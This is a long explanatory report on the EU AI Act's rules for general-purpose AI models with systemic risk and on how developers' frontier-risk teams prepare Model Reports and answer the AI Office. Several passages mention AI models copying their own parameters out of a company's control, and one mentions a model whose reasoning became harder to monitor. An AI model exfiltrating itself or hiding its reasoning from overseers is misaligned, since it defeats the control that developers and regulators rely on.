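# How AI developers' frontier-risk teams deal with the EU AI Office

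## The EU rules for the most powerful AI models and the teams they affect

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and places the heaviest duties on companies that offer the most capable of them in the EU. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce that chapter, and it does so through its AI Office. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore answer to a public supervisor on matters they used to settle largely in-house, including which dangerous capabilities to test for and whether a model is safe enough to release.

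### Which models the strictest duties cover

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. This definition contains no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rule of thumb. A model should normally qualify if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training computation) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

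General-purpose AI models with systemic risk are a much smaller class. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that depend on those models. The impact must come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model falls into the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

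The guidelines approximate the training computation of a standard dense transformer large language model as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Providers must add the computation used for later fine-tuning and for generating any non-public synthetic training data, but they need not count computation used to test the model. By July 2025 the class already included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to CSET (2025), a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University.

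A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies allocate computing power long before a large training run, the notice can be due before the model is finished. When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question, and its evidence should include forecast or actual test results. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. It interprets the rules to mean that a model with good safeguards still belongs in the class, and that the safeguards count towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk.

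### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, lists four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, ready for the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
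- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, and these affect the work of safety researchers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it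 runs on against cyberattack. The Commission counts serious security breaches as reportable incidents, and its guidelines expressly mention a model that copies its own parameters out of the company's control.

These duties continue after release. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run and to include every later change the same provider makes, and it expects providers to assess risk throughout. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk a provider may accept.

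### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in some of that detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and elsewhere. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with models in the systemic-risk class. Under that chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a company adopts a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risks. It also commits to basing its decision to proceed with a model on whether the risks are acceptable, and to sending the AI Office a Model Report before release.

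The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI appears separately because it signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not listed. Its head of international affairs announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to Khayat of the law firm UGGC Avocats. The Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear, and signatories may withdraw at any time.

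Under Article 55 of the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, that is, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Only following such a standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume it complies with the Act. Article 53 makes the same distinction. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code also offers a "presumption of conformity", but the wording of Article 55 does not support this. The Commission's guidelines state the difference explicitly, and PYMNTS's *European Commission Provides Guidelines for Complying With AI Act* (2025) reported at the time that signing the Code would bring no such presumption. The Code's drafters also wrote that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

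As the Commission describes it, Article 56, which governs codes of practice, also creates no presumption that everyone who follows a code obeys the law. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, assess whether a code is adequate. They found this one adequate, and Metaverse Law's *Overview* dates the Commission's formal opinion to 1 August 2025. The Commission may go further and approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that gives the code "general validity" across the EU, but this does not create a presumption of compliance. This is the Commission's own interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

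Signing still has considerable practical benefits. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. CSET's description is therefore closer to how a company may experience supervision than to its position in a dispute. In a dispute, the AI Office could accept that a signatory had followed the Code and still find that it had breached the Act.

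A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must prove compliance by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". The European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

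### The timetable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the European Commission had no power to enforce them, and the AI Office relied on informal cooperation. The Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August.

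Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later versions from the same provider as the same model, so an older model that is still being developed can keep the 2027 deadline. A developer may therefore have one team of researchers testing models with different deadlines.

### Frontier-risk units and their neighbours

A frontier-risk unit is a developer's team that tests models for dangerous capabilities and judges whether safeguards are adequate. The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. CSET's list of methods for assessing such risks includes benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), red teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour) and human uplift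 studies (which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help). The results inform the team's judgement about release, which senior managers may accept or overrule.

Three other groups of staff also work with the Act. Lawyers interpret the Act, decide what the company must disclose and defend it if the Commission alleges a breach. Compliance staff turn legal duties into assigned tasks, deadlines and records, and check that the tasks get done. Public-policy staff deal with governments over what the rules should be, typically by negotiating texts such as a code of practice. In a small company one person may do several of these jobs.

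Suppose a model under test copies its parameters to an outside server. The frontier-risk unit, probably with the security team, would work out what the model did and why the safeguards failed. Lawyers would judge whether the event met the definition of a serious incident, compliance staff would make sure the report was sent on time, and policy staff might brief officials. A responsible developer would want the technical investigation even if no regulator existed. The other tasks are largely regulator-facing work, which means preparing reports, answers, briefings or model access for a public authority.

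The Code's commitments do not require a company to divide the labour this way. Signatories must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), none of which is a department. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this allocation as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters to a frontier-risk unit because large evaluations compete with training and paying customers for the same chips.

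### Does contact with the AI Office change the work?

The rules clearly create paperwork. It is much harder to establish whether contact with the AI Office changes what a frontier-risk unit works on or only adds people who write to the regulator. The work would change if, for example, the unit added a new test, set a stricter threshold for release, or moved researchers to a risk that officials keep asking about. If the unit runs the tests it had already planned and a new colleague describes them in the Commission's format, the work has not changed. A worse possibility is that the researchers write the reports themselves and have less time to test.

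There are reasons to expect some real change. CSET judged in 2025 that the safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices", which would leave signatories with work to do. The AI Office also encourages informal cooperation during a model's training, when the developer can still revise its testing plan. However, the Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act, and a company that believes its existing tests satisfy Article 55 has reason to spend its extra effort explaining them.

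Outside researchers can see little of the relevant evidence, so they cannot simply compare a unit's plans before and after a letter from the Commission. Providers send Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports through EU SEND, a confidential channel described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the Act requires the authorities to protect any trade secrets they receive. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this limit for shielding companies from public scrutiny. The Commission also has not publicly identified the companies that received its first safety requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

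The remaining evidence is indirect. The legal texts establish what a company must produce but not who produces it. The public record of supervision shows some of the subjects the regulator has raised, but seldom the companies' replies. For example, Uuk (2026) reported in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Job advertisements describe the work a company wants a new employee to do, which may differ from what that person ends up doing.

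Companies also publish their safety frameworks, and readers can compare versions from before and after the Code, although new capabilities or an accident could equally explain a revision. Some companies also publish their own accounts of compliance. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI had done so, shortly before enforcement began. Such accounts show what a company claims to do, but the company chooses what to include. Dated decisions to pause training or delay a release are harder to embellish. Readers can compare their dates with those of the regulator's questions, but a decision that follows a question may have another cause. Studies of other supervised industries come closest to measuring the effect of supervision itself, but those industries' risks and regulators may differ considerably from those of AI developers.

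## What a developer must report about each model

The Model Report is the most detailed evidence of the work that EU supervision creates, because its required contents are public even though the reports are not. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the rules in seven measures of its safety and security chapter. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 cover the contents, 7.6 covers updates and 7.7 covers delivery. A signatory normally writes one report per model, but it may combine models if the AI Office could not understand one assessment without the other. It may also refer to documents it has already sent, and smaller companies may give less detail.

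*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a hypothetical compliance team at a developer preparing its first Model Report that spring. Such a team could assemble the document but would have to get most of the contents from colleagues. A company's Framework must describe how it divides responsibility for systemic risk, as the European Commission notes in its study of that commitment, but the company decides who drafts each part of a Model Report. Outsiders can only infer who holds the information by looking at who does the underlying work, which varies between companies.

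### The model and the reasons for releasing it

Under Measure 7.1, signatories describe the model's architecture, training method and training data in general terms and explain how the model differs from their others. The researchers who trained the model know this best. Signatories also describe the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) and its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). The frontier-risk unit will have studied these in its tests.

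Product staff would describe how customers use the model and how the company expects them to use it. The description must include any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate AI models. For example, if a frontier-risk team uses the model to grade another model's test answers, the company must tell the AI Office.

The company must also list the versions of the model it offers or uses and say how their safeguards and risks differ. It must describe how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. It must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The staff who train the model's behaviour probably write most of this material already.

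Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify its decision to proceed by explaining in detail why it concluded that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company applies criteria from its own Framework. These are normally risk tiers that it defines by what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company must also allow a safety margin, because testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, the model may improve after testing, or users may find a way around the safeguards. The Code does not specify the size of the margin, so each company chooses it along with the criteria.

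The report must cover the technical analysis behind this argument, which the frontier-risk unit would have, and how the decision to release the model was reached, which the managers who approved it would know. It must also state whether governments, outside evaluators or other external parties influenced the decision.

The company must also set out the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. Suppose it released a model because the model could not carry out a serious cyberattack without an expert's help. One such condition could be the arrival of a new tool that removes the need for the expert. The company would then have grounds to update the report, so someone has to watch for such a tool. This could add significant work for a frontier-risk team, but the company writes the conditions itself, and vague ones would need little monitoring.

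### Test methods and results

The frontier-risk unit mainly handles the first part of Measure 7.3, the longest of the seven measures. The company must explain how it identified the systemic risks, how each might lead to harm, and how likely and severe that harm would be. It may express these estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when fully elicited, meaning when testers have drawn out the strongest performance they can. This comparison requires testing more than the version on sale.

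The report must contain all evaluation results that matter for understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the company describes the tasks, the scoring and the techniques testers used to bring out the model's abilities. It also compares scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human performance.

For each relevant evaluation, the developer must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. These help the AI Office interpret the score. A model that completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks may have lacked the skill for the rest, refused them or run into a software fault, and the samples can help an official tell which. Random selection also stops the developer from sending only flattering examples.

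Five samples are too few to reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 10% of its runs, the chance that five independent samples all miss it is 0.9^5, or about 59%. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, the chance rises to 95%, and it would take about 300 samples to bring it down to 5%. The AI Office can ask for a larger random set afterwards. The company must also send any trajectory (a record of the model's steps through a task) that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but this rule only helps with rare behaviour that the company's testers have noticed.

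The report must also describe the access and resources the company gave its evaluation teams. According to Samwald and colleagues, those teams need relevant expertise, enough computing power to repeat tests, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods. A developer that gave its testers a week would have to disclose this to its regulator, which could help a frontier-risk unit when it argues with managers about a release date.

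### Safeguards, security and future plans

Measure 7.3 also requires the company to list all safety mitigations, explain why they are robust enough against deliberate attempts to defeat them, and state their limitations. Engineers who build filters and train the model to refuse dangerous requests would describe the safeguards, and the frontier-risk unit would have evidence of how well they work. One possible limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes later instances harder to spot. Attackers could exploit a list of such weaknesses, so the company has good reason to withhold parts of it from the public.

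The security team would explain which attackers the company intends to withstand and how. Signatories must at least plan for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's control, and for outside attackers without state backing. The Code's glossary describes these outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The chapter lists specific protections, such as encrypting stored model parameters, and a company that replaces one must show that its alternative achieves the same purpose.

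Research leaders would have the plans for the next six months, which the report must cover. It must outline the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that the company intends to use to develop the model further. It must also describe how the capabilities and behaviour of future versions and more advanced models may differ, and which new safeguards the company intends to add. The AI Office accepts that such plans may change, but a frontier-risk unit may still have to forecast dangerous capabilities before there is a model to test, and researchers may have to share plans with the unit earlier than they otherwise would.

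### External evaluators and new techniques

Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches any available reports from independent evaluators of the model and external security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. The company must explain why it chose them, and may have them describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office, so that officials get an account the developer did not write. The frontier-risk unit probably manages the relationship with the evaluators, with lawyers' help on the contracts.

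A company that used no independent evaluator must justify the omission. It can show that the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or that it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. A public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days would count as an early search. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

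Some developers may already do most of what this measure requires. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a grading of developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers. The index also gives failing grades to Mistral and xAI, which have both signed the safety chapter. Companies with weak practices could have to change much more, though a low grade does not show which tests are missing.

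Measure 7.5 covers developments that may change the risks from AI more widely. Examples include a far more efficient architecture, a new scaling law (a regular relation such as that between training computation and performance) and techniques that make it easier to train a model across several sites. A company should also report changes that affect safeguards, such as people no longer being able to follow its model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers). The researchers who design and train models would know about most of these first.

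The AI Office has a particular reason to want information about much more efficient training methods, because such a method could give a model below the law's computation threshold the same capabilities as models above it. Developers that discover these methods have strong commercial reasons to keep them secret, so this may be among the hardest parts of the report to write frankly.

### When the AI Office receives a report

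A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. It may redact only what the national security laws that apply to it require. Measure 7.7 does not require the company to delay release until officials have read the report or approved the model. Before release, therefore, the report can influence the company mainly because the company knows a regulator will soon see its reasoning.

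The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, containing the reasons for proceeding required by Measure 7.2 and the wider developments covered by Measure 7.5. The test results, samples and security details can follow, so for about three weeks after a release the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

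After release, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. A serious incident or near miss could provide such grounds, even if it involved a similar model from another company. So could new tools, extra training, a change in how customers use the model, or better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. Serious incidents also have their own, shorter reporting deadlines.

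Some of these changes become visible only once people use the model. CADE, a civil-society project, reports in *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* that the AI Office met with signatories on 17 July 2026 and discussed how information about real-world use could complement the tests companies run before release. Product and support staff may therefore have information that leads the frontier-risk unit to reopen a question it had settled.

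The company must finish an update to its report within a "reasonable" time after learning that one is needed. It has five business days to send the update after "confirming" it, which means getting the approvals that its own procedures require. A slow internal sign-off can therefore delay delivery. But when a deliberate change to the model calls for an update, the company must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before it offers the change on the market.

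A company's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. There are three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the company last sent a report or update;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

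To use the "similarly safe or safer" exception, the company compares the new model with one it knows well and has already assessed and reported, or one on the market before the Code appeared. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must generally be no higher than the comparison model's, and the company must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

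The six-monthly update is based on a full risk assessment, although the company can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. This could be a good use of a frontier-risk unit's time if the model has gained new abilities, but if little has changed, researchers could end up writing a document with almost no new information for the AI Office. The exceptions and the reuse of earlier work reduce the work involved, but some remains.

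Companies submit the Framework separately. A company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies as a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. Under Measure 1.4, the company then has five business days to give the AI Office the full, unredacted text. The same deadline applies to updates, each of which must include a log of what changed and why.

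### A release calendar for an invented model

Suppose that a signatory releases its most capable model in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. The AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and accepts an interim report. In June the company decides to let the model operate a user's computer, a change that undermines its earlier argument that the model could do little harm on its own. If business days run from Monday to Friday and no public holidays intervene, the calendar looks like this:

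| Date in 2027 | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The company releases the model and sends an interim report | It must send the interim report without delay |
| Monday 22 March | Last day to send the full Model Report | 15 business days after release |
| Thursday 3 June | Managers approve an updated report on the new tool | The company must finish the assessment and update before it offers the tool |
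| Monday 7 June | Customers gain access to the tool | The assessment and updated report are complete |
| Thursday 10 June | The company sends the update on the last permitted day | Five business days after approval |
| Friday 10 December | Last day for the six-monthly update | Six months after the June update |

The December date assumes that the six months run from the last report or update, because the Code does not specify when they start. This seems reasonable, since the exception for unchanged models uses that date too. If the period ran from the release regardless of later updates, the deadline would be 1 September. If the company planned to release a more capable model on 5 January 2028, it could skip the December update. A developer that replaces its best model every few months may rarely write a six-monthly update, because it will be writing new Model Reports instead.

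The frontier-risk unit's work begins well before March. Twenty business days of testing from Monday 1 February would end on Friday 26 February, leaving only a weekend to analyse the results and decide on the release. Even on that unworkable schedule, a company that first needed a 20-day public call for an external evaluator would have to open it by 4 January. In practice, it would have to plan the tests in 2026. The three-week extension in March gives staff more time to write up results, but the company must still complete its risk assessment before release.

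The calendar also shows that the AI Office can learn of a change after customers do. The company must complete the updated report before it offers the computer-use tool on 7 June, but may send the report three days later. Officials who wanted to discuss the tool before its release would have to learn of it some other way, perhaps from the six-month plans in the March report.

### Records and public summaries

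Companies keep some information on file and give it to the AI Office only on request. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, their evaluations and their safety mitigations. They must keep this documentation for at least ten years after release. They must also record the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for relying on a particular method as best practice or state of the art. They may keep these records in different places and compile them only when the AI Office asks. This limits routine paperwork, but staff still have to write down their reasons at the time, since they may struggle to reconstruct them years later.

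Companies similarly provide the model documentation under the Code's transparency chapter on request. Under the AI Office's text of the Code, officials must state the legal basis and purpose of a request and may ask only for items they strictly need. A company with a systemic-risk model therefore keeps files that may never be requested, and also sends the AI Office a Model Report without being asked.

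The public receives much less. If Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summary of its Model Report, the summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its protections. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's published summary of its Framework under the Code and its safety framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. Christoph had argued that the EU should encourage this kind of reuse, so that developers can satisfy several regulators with one set of documents. But the summary covers the company's general approach and does not replace a summary of each model's Model Report.

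It is harder to tell which companies have published Model Report summaries. The Code prescribes no title or format for them, so a company could use a document it already publishes under another name. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company considers that document its summary under Measure 10.2.

Most of the public criticism of missing summaries concerns a separate duty, the summary of training content that Article 53 requires. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* criticised OpenAI, Google and xAI for publishing none. OpenAI and xAI had each published at least one by the time of a later review, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The Lab, a research group in Dublin, noted that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab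 suggested that Sol may be built on Luna and so need no summary of its own.

The Lab also objected that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in lawsuits over AI training. These findings suggest that some developers do the minimum, or less, when they must publish something. But they are weak evidence about Model Reports, because developers send those to a regulator in confidence and probably have other staff write them.

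### What the regulator sees that the public does not

Developers usually publish a system card describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards when they release an important model. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page, for example, directs readers interested in safety to the company's system cards and its Preparedness Framework. A system card may contain much of the same information as a Model Report, but the developer has more freedom to decide what to include.

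The card for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra shows how much a developer may disclose voluntarily. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses during a test, testers may not be able to tell whether it could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes. The company risked overestimating the model's abilities to avoid missing a dangerous one, and it disclosed this choice in the card. In a Model Report, it would have to explain the scoring and also supply random samples, which an official could use to begin to judge how many of the successes were refusals.

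The same card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend), and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. The public card covers the problem and OpenAI's general answer to it. The AI Office should also receive OpenAI's detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, the safety margin, and the conditions under which OpenAI would consider that argument to have failed.

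The AI Office's advantage over the public is even greater on subjects that developers have good reason to keep out of a system card, such as the details of their security, the resources they gave their testers and their plans for the next six months. The AI Office can also ask for more samples or for the records behind a decision, while the public generally has to accept the developer's account.

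Martino Lena argues that this access may be less useful than it appears, because a company can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little. Companies have considerable discretion over how much they justify, and they need not say that a choice such as how to score refusals is a judgement about which error is worse. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices and require developers to explain each choice.

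Her criticism is strongest where officials do not know that a choice exists. They should learn of some of these choices from the scoring rules in the Model Report, and once they know of a choice, Measure 10.1 gives them a basis for requesting the company's reasons. But words such as "high-level", "detailed" and "appropriate" are loose enough that two companies could both claim to have followed Measure 7.3 after giving the AI Office very different amounts of evidence.

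The Code does not show which kind of report a company sends, or whether anyone at the AI Office studies it. A request for more random samples would be a good sign that an official had read the evaluation results and found something to question. These exchanges are normally confidential, so outsiders would probably learn of such a request only if the company or the Commission disclosed it.

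## How the AI Office has questioned developers

Most public information about the AI Office's letters to developers comes from a lawyer who represents providers and from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, who has described the letters to journalists. Their accounts give little idea of the exact wording. But the legal powers behind the questions are public, and they determine what a developer risks by refusing to answer or answering badly.

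### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or for any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must supply the information. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains fully responsible for their answers.

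Before it sends a request, the AI Office "may initiate a structured dialogue" with the provider. The Act also allows such a dialogue before the AI Office requests access to a model or asks for corrective measures. The dialogue is optional in each case, so a developer could not use the lack of one as a reason to ignore a formal request.

It is less clear how binding the first letters were. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reported that they were titled "Simple request for information". The Act uses that term elsewhere, in its rules on AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) that the AI Office supervises. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office may seek information about such a system by simple request or by decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading. If the request is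 made by decision, the company also risks a fine for an incomplete answer, and it can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision.

Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction, and neither do the procedural rules the Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Mondaq therefore treats requests to model providers as legally binding. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores both. This resembles the two steps of Article 75a, so the Commission may have borrowed both the label and the practice to keep the first exchange friendly. A company that relied on the label to stay silent would still be taking a considerable risk, because the wording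 of Article 91 gives it no right to do so.

The power to interview staff has caused similar confusion. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, wrote that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. That power comes from Article 75a, which lets officials inspecting a company's premises ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. Articles 91 to 93 and the procedural rules do not include it. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* had already explained that, under the original Act, the Commission could conduct interviews and inspections only when it took on the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that polices products on sale.

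The distinction may matter less for a company like OpenAI, which builds ChatGPT on its own models. The AI Office supervises AI systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model. It could therefore inspect OpenAI over ChatGPT and presumably question an employee who had tested the model behind it. But officials may enter only premises in the EU, so a frontier-risk unit in California would be more likely to deal with them in writing.

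### Access to models

If documents are not enough to assess whether a provider complies, the AI Office may evaluate the provider's model after consulting the AI Board. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against such risks. Of the dialogues mentioned in the Act, this one would involve the frontier-risk unit most, since its staff could answer many of the questions.

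Under the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, the Commission can demand to use the model through an API (an interface through which software sends inputs and receives outputs) and to see the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it. Officials may inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with the model, and may ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. They can also set a minimum connection speed, because an evaluation that needs thousands of runs would be impractical on a slow connection.

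The Commission may tell the company to turn off any logging that would record what officials do with the model. This prevents a developer from learning which tests the regulator uses and training the next model to pass them. It also means the company's own testers could learn little from the officials' tests. For them, an evaluation would mostly mean the extra work of preparing a version of the model, explaining how to run it and making sure that nothing "materially impede[s]" the test.

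The Commission can hire outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before appointing one, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but because developers also hire outside testers, some of the people who know these models best may have trouble showing that they are independent. The developer may object in writing to the choice of expert.

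### Corrective measures and fines

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may ask a provider to change. The Commission may tell a provider to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and training-data summaries, or to appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It may also request safeguards against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office would therefore have to test the model, or have experts test it, before requiring a new safeguard, even if the provider's reply to a letter was worrying.

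The Commission may also ask a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Article 93 requires such a measure to be necessary and appropriate, but does not expressly require an evaluation first. Read literally, this would let the Commission have a whole model removed from the market on less evidence than it needs to request a filter. That would be odd, and a company facing such a request would probably challenge it in court.

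During the structured dialogue, a provider can avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk itself. The Commission may make that offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. The dialogue can therefore change a developer's safety work directly. For example, a company might promise not to give a model access to a certain tool until the model's safeguards improve, and its frontier-risk team would then have to show that they had improved.

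The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, fails to answer a request, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, and one with a turnover of €2 billion up to €60 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

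Christoph also gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that ignore requests or refuse access. Article 101 has no such ceiling for model providers, and Mondaq attributes those figures to the rules on AI systems. A developer therefore faces the same maximum fine for hiding a bad test result as for the breach the result would reveal, although the actual amount depends on how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. Mondaq advises companies to review and verify their answers carefully before sending them, so even an easy question takes considerable work to answer.

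Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

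The Commission can fine a company up to five years after a breach ends. A request for information, or even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027 and the Commission sent a request on 1 March 2030, it could fine the company until 2035. Further requests could extend this to 2037, or later if a court case suspended the period. A test that a frontier-risk team runs in 2027 may therefore matter in a dispute long after the people who ran it have left.

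### A year of talks without enforcement powers

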